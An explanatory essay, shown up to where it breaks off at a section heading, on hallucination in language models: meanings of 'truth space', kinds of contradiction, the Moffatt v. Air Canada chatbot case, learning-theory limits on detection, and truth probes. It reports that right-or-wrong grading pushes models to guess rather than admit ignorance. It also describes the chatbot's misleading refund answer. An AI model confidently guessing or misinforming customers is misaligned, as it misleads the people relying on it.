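# Whether an external truth constraint can let an AI system tell valid outputs from contradictory ones

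## What "truth space" could mean, and the kinds of contradiction

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives high probability to what people wrote. Later training shapes how it answers users. The resulting systems answer questions, summarise documents and write software. They also hallucinate, producing plausible statements that are false or that no source supports, and they sometimes contradict themselves.

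Most proposed remedies add a truth constraint, a rule or component that blocks or penalises an output for being false or contradictory. Some constraints rely on material outside the model, such as a store of verified facts or a list of known errors. Others only compare the model's answers with one another. Researchers disagree about how much such comparison can achieve on its own.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, supplies no truth constraint. It minimises a loss that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives as L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]. Here x is a piece of text drawn from the training data, p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to it, and E is the average over such pieces. The formula has no term for truth, so if people often write a certain falsehood, the model lowers its loss by assigning that falsehood high probability.

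Likely statements are often true, because people mostly write, for example, that Paris is in France. But *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that likelihood and truth can diverge sharply, even on simple, uncontroversial statements chosen so that the models very likely had the relevant knowledge. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish–English translations, so the model tended to give the false sentences higher probability. A plausible reason is that "Paris is not in France" still combines words that often occur together.

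### Three uses of "truth space"

The phrase "truth space" has no settled technical meaning. It can mean a set of statements, a database or a part of the model, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

The truth space can mean the set of all valid statements. Kalai and colleagues use such a set when they divide plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, counting "I don't know" as valid. The set is a mathematical object that exists whether or not anyone can list its members, and defining it doesn't provide a way to check outputs.

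Engineers can, by contrast, build a store of facts. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes enforcing "truth constraints" with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The system extracts claims from the model's text, checks them against the graph and its rules, and replaces any claim that fails with an abstention. *Truth-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes an oracle that intervenes earlier in the process, marking each candidate token as safe or unsafe before the model emits it. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) says that the model supplies coherence and the oracle enforces truth. Strictly speaking, the oracle enforces agreement with the store, which may lack some true claims or contain entries that are wrong or out of date.

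The phrase can also refer to a region of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, trained a small network to find what they call a "truthful space" there, and shifted the activations within it to make answers more truthful. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain how training could produce such a region even though the training loss doesn't measure truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that tracks the difference predicts the next words better. In their simplified setting, though, a subject's "true" attribute is just the one that appears frequently in the training data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that not every model has a tidy region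 of this kind.

The three uses of "truth space" differ in whether they include a popular misconception. The set of valid statements excludes it by definition. A store of statements excludes it if the people who filled the store checked their facts. A region shaped in training by how often statements appear may well include it among the truths.

### Four kinds of contradiction

A sentence in a model's answer can contradict another sentence in that answer, another answer by the same model, a text the user supplied, or facts about the world. How to check for a contradiction depends on which of these the sentence is compared with.

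*Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims within one answer as contradictory only if they cannot both be true and they concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measurement convention. The answer must also not withdraw either claim or present it as merely an alternative. In one of the paper's examples, an answer identifies an artifact as a bronze *zun* and closes by naming it a bronze *ding*, which is a different type of Chinese vessel. The conditions matter because careless checkers report contradictions that aren't there. For example, "The shop opens at nine" and "the shop opens at ten on Sundays" do not contradict each other, and neither do a first attempt and its explicit correction. The check requires only the answer and enough understanding of the words to know that a *zun* is not a *ding*.

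In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had a model write a second sentence on the same point as the first and compared the two. They define a self-contradiction as two logically inconsistent sentences, x and x′, that the same model generates from the same context c. In one example, ChatGPT gave the researcher William T. Freeman's date of birth as 15 August 1955, then gave the year as 1960 on a second request.

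Such pairs can arise when a model's parameters encode inconsistent information about one subject. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, 2026) studies this condition, which is called intra-memory conflict. Such pairs can also arise when the model has no reliable information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

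Detecting a contradiction with a supplied text requires a different comparison, between the output and that text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article about a company called TechCorp, whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The model's summary says that TechCorp "exceeded analyst expectations" with revenue of $2.1 billion. The summary is consistent with itself, and the model might produce it every time, so only comparing it with the article will reveal the error. An encyclopedia would not help, because the user set the article as the standard.

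When a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and supplies no text, the standard for a correct answer is the official record of the prize. Liu and colleagues' example answer names Haruki Murakami, but Jon Fosse won. The checker has to consult the record or a trustworthy copy, because the answer does not contradict itself, there is no document to compare it with, and asking again reveals the error only if the model changes its answer.

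These cases overlap in practice, and papers name them differently. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Liu and colleagues report an older usage from work on summaries, in which an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that can't be verified from the source but may be true.

To remove the ambiguity, Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who calls an output a hallucination should first specify a reference world (the facts that count as true for the task), a view (the part of that world the model can observe) and a conflict policy (the rule for what prevails when sources disagree). Given a world W and a policy P, a function T(x, c) labels each claim c in the answer to an input x as true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is labeled false.

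Their Sherlock Holmes example shows why the policy matters. A user supplies the sentence that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This answer is wrong under a policy that puts the supplied text first and correct under one that puts the real world first. Supplied texts can also contradict each other, for instance when one of two retrieved documents is outdated. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as inter-context conflict, separate from a clash between the prompt and what the model has stored. Without a policy, a checker can detect that two documents contradict each other but cannot choose between them.

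Many practical checkers return only pass or fail, with no value for "unknown", so their designers must decide which result to give a claim that the reference neither supports nor excludes.

### Consistency and truth

If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction alone is not enough to tell which. Both may be false. When Mündler and colleagues had people annotate ChatGPT's self-contradictions in 2023, both sentences were false in 63.1% of the pairs. A system that resolved each contradiction by keeping one of the two sentences would have kept a false one in most cases, however well it chose.

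Finding no contradiction establishes much less. A set of statements is consistent if they could all be true in some possible situation, and true if they all hold in the actual one. Ten yes-or-no questions with no logical bearing on one another have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. All are consistent, but only one is entirely right, and one is entirely wrong. Logical links between questions rule out some combinations, so consistency checks do better on tightly connected material such as a calculation, but these links seldom rule out every false combination. A system could expand the Murakami answer into a consistent story in which his name is announced in October 2023 and he gives a Nobel lecture that December, even though every sentence in it would be false.

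The same problem arises for the coherence theory of truth, which holds that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that almost any proposition coheres with some set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* gives the example that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of propositions and "Jane Austen died in her bed" with another. Defenders of the theory reply that the specified set must be one people actually believe, which rules out the set in which Austen was hanged. This reply has some force in philosophy but is little help to an engineer, because it selects a set on grounds other than consistency. Somebody has to make the same kind of selection for a language model, and the fact that the model's outputs agree with each other is not a reason to select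 them.

A more modest view treats coherence as a fallible test of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* reports that some followers of C. I. Lewis compare coherence to agreement among witnesses in court, whose testimonies can together support a verdict although none would suffice alone. Agreement among witnesses is persuasive because they could have erred separately. Ten answers from one model, however, come from the same parameters and training data, so a shared error can produce all ten.

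Kalai and colleagues report that in ten independent trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. The correct number is 1, so a majority vote would have been wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, counted the letters correctly without consulting any outside source. The question contained all the information needed for the count, whereas a model asked for Kalai's birthday could not work out the date from the question alone.

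### The Air Canada case

The worked example for each mechanism is a dispute over an airline refund. The facts come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot told customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" that they could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page on the site, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after the travel was complete.

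Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. He said Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

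Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so a language model may have written the answer or an employee may have scripted it. The case therefore illustrates a type of error but is not evidence of how often language models make it.

The checks in later sections compare three claims from the chatbot's answer with one stored rule: Air Canada does not accept requests for bereavement fares after travel is complete.

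- The fare claim: Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family.
- The after-travel claim: a customer who has already travelled can still apply for the reduced fare.
- The 90-day claim: the customer must apply within 90 days of the date of issue of the ticket.

Neither side disputed the fare claim. The after-travel claim contradicts the stored rule. The 90-day claim, taken alone, is unknown because the rule sets no deadline. A checker that accepts any claim the rule does not contradict would accept it. The same checker would also accept a claim that the limit is 30 days, even though the two limits cannot both be correct.

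The three claims are consistent with one another, so a reader who had only the chatbot's answer would have found nothing wrong. Nobody recorded whether the chatbot gave other customers a different answer. If its designers had given it the bereavement page, the claim about applying after travel contradicted a supplied text. If they had not, the claim contradicted only the world, in this case the policy that the airline's staff applied. In his point about trustworthiness, Rivers was in effect asking for what Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy. Moffatt had two statements from the same company and no reason to trust the page over the chatbot.

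A careful reader can find some contradictions, like the one between the two vessel names, in the answer itself. Others show up only when someone checks the answer against the rule, the article or the prize record. Which ones can a system detect from the model's own outputs and activations, and which require an external source?

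## What learning theory says about telling valid outputs from errors

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what an algorithm can infer from examples. Its theorems about hallucination apply to models of any size and design, because they concern what can be inferred from the training data, regardless of how a particular network processes it. They also assume, as a simplification, that every statement is either valid or an error and that nobody disputes which.

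### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues connect the errors a model generates to a test they call "Is-It-Valid". V is the set of valid strings and E is the set of plausible errors. Each string in the test has an equal chance of being a sample from the training distribution, which the theorem assumes is free of errors, or an error picked at random from E. A classifier must label the string as valid or as an error.

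Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability p̂(x) to every string x. It accepts x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the probability that the classifier labels a test string wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors.
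- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the accepted strings as a group and the share of the training distribution that they make up.

A model that does badly on the test must generate many errors, unless valid strings are common relative to errors or the model is poorly calibrated.

The proof treats accepted and rejected strings separately. An error that the classifier accepts appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. A valid string that the classifier rejects appears in the test with probability p(x)/2, where p is the training distribution, so doubling the sum of these probabilities gives the share of the training distribution that the classifier rejects. The model must generate rejected strings with the same total probability, to within δ. At most |V|/|E|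 of that probability can go to valid strings, because there are at most |V| of them and the model generates each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, and adding these to the accepted errors gives the bound.

When the model answers questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question, and |E| becomes the smallest number of wrong ones. A question asking for a birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier is wrong on 10% of test strings and δ is 0.02. The bound is then 2 × 0.1 − 2/364 − 0.02, so at least about 17% of the model's replies are errors.

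The bound is almost exact in an extreme case. Suppose the training sample contains none of the birthdays in question, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is then 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

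The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Suppose a model gives the accepted strings too little probability as a group. Multiplying all their probabilities by a factor slightly above one, and rescaling the rest to fit, would lower the training loss. If the model gives them too much, a factor slightly below one would do the same. A model that has reached a minimum of the loss, and is flexible enough to make such adjustments, therefore gives them neither too much nor too little. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

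### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a model will lack the facts it needs. They consider arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. They use a method from Alan Turing. If 20% of the observations in a sample occurred exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly 20%.

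The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of the N training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training data. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate on arbitrary facts satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is again the smallest number of wrong replies to a question. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound for birthdays is about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, which makes the bound uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is about the singleton rate when N is large, so the bound cannot be raised much. *Innovation* (2026) restates in similar terms Kalai and Vempala's earlier result that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the "missing mass", the probability of facts absent from its training data.

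Capitals of countries appear often in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. An ordinary person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, points out that references to books and articles fit this pattern less well. People mention a publication in many places, so few references should be singletons, yet models have often invented them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. The paper suggests that a neural network may represent such material poorly, and that a database of titles would be more reliable.

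A poor model can err even with ample data. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", so it must be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" as the ending. Some questions also have a definite answer that no feasible computation can find, such as the content of a securely encrypted message.

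### Models that never err

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable for every language model, although headlines about this research often say it is. Their counterexample is a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A model that always replies "I don't know" also never errs.

Such systems can avoid errors without violating the bound because they are badly calibrated. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 10% of the replies in the training distribution, and a model gives it every time. The classifier accepts only that reply, so δ is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. It rejects all the correct dates, so err_iiv is 0.45. The bound is 2 × 0.45 − 2/364 − 0.9, which is below zero, so it doesn't require the model to make any errors.

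Similarly, when an external truth constraint replaces unsupported claims with abstentions, it moves the system's output away from the training distribution, and δ grows. The theorem therefore allows a truth constraint, but a system that obeys one will predict human text less accurately. Kalai and colleagues also mention a 2018 learning algorithm that reduces errors by querying a validity oracle, such as a person who judges outputs. The algorithm needs a reasonable amount of data but an impractical amount of computation.

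Other researchers have argued on different grounds that hallucination is inevitable. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, reviews arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, from the halting problem (no program can determine in every case whether another program will stop) and from the fact that no model can learn every computable function. He also cites a result by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. These claims are compatible, because a model that must fail on some questions may still fail rarely. None of them proves that transformers, the networks behind current models, cannot track truth at all.

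### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading of models discourages this. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a model can only gain by guessing instead of answering "I don't know." Even a birthday picked at random has an expected score of 1/365. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed use this kind of grading. The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

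They propose subtracting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If a model is correct with probability q, its expected score from answering is q − (1−q)·t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so answering gains 0.2 points on average when the model has an 80% chance of being right and loses 0.2 when it has a 70% chance. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9.

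Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before it answers, reduces hallucinations. But right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. Searching also doesn't help much with errors of calculation, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the argument on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The paper reports accuracy and a score that subtracts one point per error, so the difference between them gives the share of wrong answers to within about a percentage point.

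| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a third to two-thirds of the errors without using any outside source. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose between systems by accuracy would have left it out. With a one-point penalty for errors, the check raised every score. Most of the remaining errors were ones that the model made twice or failed to recognise as disagreements.

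Stating the penalty in the question had limited benefit. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Their confidence was too high for them to follow the rule. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users seldom specify a confidence threshold.

### Learning from true statements alone

The Is-It-Valid test includes errors, but a training corpus doesn't come with a list of labeled errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether a detector could work without such a list.

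Hallucination detection can be modeled as a game between an adversary and a detector. The game starts with a countable collection of languages, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each language is a set of strings representing the true statements in one possible world. The adversary secretly picks one language, K, as the truth, and a set G, representing everything the model might output. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step, the adversary shows the detector one string from K. Strings may repeat, but every string in K must eventually appear. The detector may also ask whether particular strings are in G, a finite number of times per step, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if, from some step on, all its guesses are right.

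Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a collection if and only if some algorithm can identify K in the limit from the same examples. One half of the proof is simple, because once an algorithm has identified K, a detector can search all possible strings in order for one that is in G but not in K.

The other half turns a detector into an identifier by running it on each candidate language as if that language were the model's output. The identifier drops any candidate that lacks one of the examples. This check cannot exclude a candidate that contains all of K and more, because no true example will ever conflict with it, but the detector will eventually report that such a candidate hallucinates. The identifier picks the first candidate that passes both checks.

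Identification is impossible even for some very simple collections of languages. One such collection contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, one for every n, together with the set of all natural numbers. If the model's output set G is the set of all natural numbers, the model hallucinates when the true language K is {1, …, n} for some n, but not when K contains every number.

Suppose some detector always succeeds. The adversary shows it 1 repeatedly. This is a presentation of {1}, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then switches to 2 and repeats it. The whole sequence is now a presentation of {1, 2}, so the detector must again guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary does the same with 3 and every number after it. The resulting sequence is a presentation of all the natural numbers, for which the right answer is that the model doesn't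 hallucinate. But the detector has given the wrong answer infinitely many times, so no detector can succeed on this collection.

Dana Angluin found the general condition in 1980. An algorithm can identify the languages in a collection if and only if each language L has a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings from L such that no language in the collection that contains all of them is a proper subset of L. The set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale here, because if m is the largest number in a proposed tell-tale, then {1, …, m} contains the whole tell-tale and is a proper subset of the natural numbers.

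Other infinite collections can be identified. If each language consists of the multiples of some number i, the greatest common divisor of the examples will settle on i, at the latest when i itself appears. This collection meets Angluin's condition, with {i} as the tell-tale, although Karbasi and colleagues present it as impossible to identify. The mistake in their example does not affect their theorem.

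Producing valid strings can be easier than detecting invalid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm that sees only true examples can eventually generate only new, valid strings. For example, one such collection contains the set of integers from −n upwards, for every n, and the set of all integers. An algorithm that always outputs one more than the largest number it has seen never makes an error, although it can't tell which language the examples come from.

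This is consistent with the argument of Kalai and colleagues that generating valid text is harder than judging it, because their theorem concerns models that match the training distribution, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may keep to a narrow part of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues note that its outputs could make up a vanishing fraction of K. A later algorithm covers half of K, the best possible guarantee, because the adversary's examples may use up the other half. The guarantee fails for uncountable collections, and Panigrahi and colleagues construct one in which an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

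### What labelled errors add

Karbasi and colleagues then change one rule so that the adversary goes through every possible string, true or false, and labels each one correctly. With these labels, a detector can succeed on every countable collection.

The detector checks each string labelled false and reports a hallucination as soon as one of them is in G. In the example with the natural numbers, let K be {1, …, 5} and let G again be the full set. The first number above 5 to appear will be labelled false, and since it is in G, the detector reports a hallucination from then on. If K is the full set, no false label ever appears, so the detector never reports a hallucination. The same reasoning covers any K and G. If a model hallucinates, G contains at least one false string, which will appear after a finite number of steps. Otherwise G contains no false strings, so the detector has nothing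 to report.

The proof is short because the labels supply nearly all the information the detector needs. The detector learns nothing general about falsehood and only recognises errors that someone has already listed. There is also no limit on how long the list may need to be. If K is {1, …, 5} and G contains those five numbers and one billion, the detector will judge the model free of errors until one billion appears on the list. Until then, it has no way to detect that this verdict is wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs in practice and what happens if some labels are mistaken. The theorem holds whether people or other models supply the labels.

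Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback, "particularly negative examples", is "fundamentally necessary" for detection, which goes further than their proof. They interpret each language as a world that settles which statements are accurate. Suppose the strings include negations, and in every world either a statement or its negation is true, but never both. No world's truths can then be a strict subset of another's, because the larger set would have to contain both a statement and its negation. A collection of such worlds meets Angluin's condition, so it can be identified from true statements alone. The negation of any falsehood the model can output is true and will eventually appear among the examples.

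The impossibility thus depends on what the true examples leave out. Real text omits most negative statements, such as that Kalai was not born on 3 July. Background knowledge can fill some of these gaps. For example, anyone who knows that a person has only one birthday can reject the other 364 dates after learning the right one.

In the Air Canada case, a file of correct answers about bereavement fares might contain nothing about applications after travel. A detector that had only this file couldn't tell whether the after-travel claim was false or just missing from the file. The airline's rule that it does not accept such requests shows that the claim is false, and so would an earlier answer that staff had marked as wrong. Neither would show whether the 90-day claim is true.

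The game also has no prompts, although whether a reply is valid usually depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues include prompts, but they assume that the prompt and the reply are enough to decide whether the reply is an error. They give an example where this fails, in which a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. Disputed statements are a problem for both papers, because when the right answer depends on a conflict policy, as with Sherlock Holmes's address, somebody has to choose the policy before anyone can label the answer. Karbasi and colleagues argue that such complications only make detection harder, which supports their negative result. By the same reasoning, their positive result may not carry over to real language.

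### Truths that no program can list

No program can produce the labelled list for one important class of statements. This follows from the undefinability of truth, a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s.

Tarski's theorem applies to a formal language that can express addition, multiplication and ordinary logic. Each sentence in the language has a code number, so sentences about numbers can indirectly be about sentences. Tarski proved that no formula True(x) in the language holds for exactly the code numbers of the language's true sentences.

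Suppose such a formula existed. A standard construction yields a sentence λ, with code number k, that is equivalent to "True(k) does not hold". If λ is true, then True(k) does not hold, so λ is not true, by the definition of the formula. If λ is false, then True(k) does not hold, which is equivalent to λ, so λ is true. Both cases are contradictory, so the formula cannot exist.

Formulas of arithmetic can describe the behaviour of any computer program. A program that correctly sorted all arithmetical sentences into true and false, or listed all the true ones and no others, would therefore provide a formula of arithmetic that defines arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved cannot exist. This limit applies to every program, including language models, regardless of training method or computing power.

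The theorem rules out only a complete checker, so a checker that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be right whenever it gives a verdict. The theorem also does not apply to some weaker languages. A program can decide every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication, and any yes-or-no query about a finite table of fares.

Karpowicz suggests the more modest target of checking whether evidence supports an answer. If someone outside the model decides what counts as evidence, a program can check whether that evidence entails the answer, under conditions that Karpowicz gives. The check requires only the answer and the evidence. A supported answer may still be false, since the evidence may be wrong.

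### The cost of checking consistency

Checking a large set of statements for consistency can take an enormous amount of computation, even though it requires no facts about the world.

The obvious method, comparing statements in pairs, can miss contradictions. Any two of the statements "Ana is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cy" and "Cy is older than Ana" are consistent, but all three can't be true. A computer can manage the 499,500 pairs in a thousand statements, but the same statements make about 166 million groups of three, and a contradiction may involve any number of statements.

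Another approach is to look for a situation where all the statements are true. If they are built from n basic yes-or-no claims with "and", "or" and "not", there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers to try. For 300 claims this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, which means that a method that solved it quickly in every case could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

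This limit applies to the worst case. Modern satisfiability programs handle many industrial problems with huge numbers of claims because those problems have structure that the programs can use. But results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936 imply that no program can decide consistency for all sets of statements that use "every" and "some" freely. A program can search for a contradiction and will eventually find one if it exists, but if there is none, the search may never end.

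An external source of facts can greatly reduce the computation this task takes. If a store gives the correct value of every basic claim, a program can evaluate every statement in one pass. The statements that come out true are also consistent with one another, because they all hold in the world the store describes. The reduction depends on how complete the store is, since each missing value doubles the number of combinations the program may have to try. Air Canada's stored rule, for example, has no value for the deadline.

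## Whether models already represent truth internally

If a language model had no internal sign of falsehood or ignorance, any system built on it would need an external truth constraint. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, December 2025) argues that models lack such a sign. It describes the transformer as a "coherence engine" that learns which words occur together, because training rewards only next-token prediction. The model places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because people mention them together, and this arrangement records nothing about who Socrates was. The model must also always produce another token, so when a prompt leads to a subject that the training text barely covers, it has only a weak signal to continue from and fills the gap with plausible detail.

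On this account, a model cannot distinguish a sparse pattern from missing or contradictory information, and no internal state corresponds to "I do not know." The model can learn to write those words, but only as another pattern that certain contexts trigger. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that only an external check can cure hallucination, not the grading changes that Kalai and colleagues propose. They cite their own Licensing Oracle, which blocked every false answer in their tests. That result is evidence that an external check can be enough, but it does not establish that one is necessary.

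Two steps in the argument are weak. Having to produce a token does not prevent a model from abstaining, because "I don't know" is a series of tokens. And a training loss with no term for truth can still lead a network to represent whether statements are true, if doing so improves its predictions. Researchers can test whether networks do this by examining their activations. If the activations for true and false statements were indistinguishable, no classifier using only those activations could sort new statements better than chance.

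### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a classifier of this kind. Bao and colleagues built theirs from short statements on six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, each labeled true or false. They ran every statement through a model and recorded the activations at the last token, where the model has processed the whole statement. Each layer produces its own activations, so they picked the layer where the true and false groups were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12.

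The simplest probe averages the vectors of the true statements, μ_T, and those of the false ones, μ_F, and takes the difference μ_T − μ_F as the "truth direction". It labels a new statement true if its vector, measured along that direction, falls beyond the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose each vector has only two activations, with μ_T = (3, 1) and μ_F = (1, 1). The direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A statement at (2.6, 4) lies beyond the midpoint, so the probe labels it true. The second activation, which might reflect the topic, has no effect. Other probes learn the direction by logistic regression, or by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

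A flexible enough probe can find patterns even in an untrained network, so Bao and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random parameters. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four types of probe scored 1.0 on the trained network and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random one, so the pattern comes from the model's training.

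Researchers can also steer a model along this direction by adding α(μ_T − μ_F) to its activations, where α sets the strength. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in Llama-3-8B, at layer 11 with α = 3, after giving the model false sentences about which languages people speak. The shift tended to raise the probability of the correct language in the next sentence, so the direction affects the model's later computation.

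TruthX, the 2024 method of Zhang, Yu and Feng, uses a more elaborate version of the same idea. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and then reconstructs them, to produce one code for meaning and another for truthfulness. Training pulls the truthfulness codes of correct answers together and pushes them away from those of incorrect ones, which produces the "truthful space". When the model generates text, TruthX shifts the truthfulness code towards those of correct answers and converts the result back into activations. The separate code for meaning is meant to keep this shift from changing the subject of the text.

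All these methods learn from labelled truths and falsehoods. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to do without the labels. For each yes-or-no question, it forms one statement that answers yes and one that answers no. A probe assigns them probabilities p₊ and p₋, and training minimises:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that outputs 0.5 twice.

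Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the method cannot determine which end of its direction is "true". More seriously, any property held by exactly one statement in each pair can bring the loss to zero. Truth is such a property, but so is being the answer most people would give. Consistency under negation therefore narrows the search without identifying truth, just as a set of statements may be consistent but false.

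### How training could produce a truth direction

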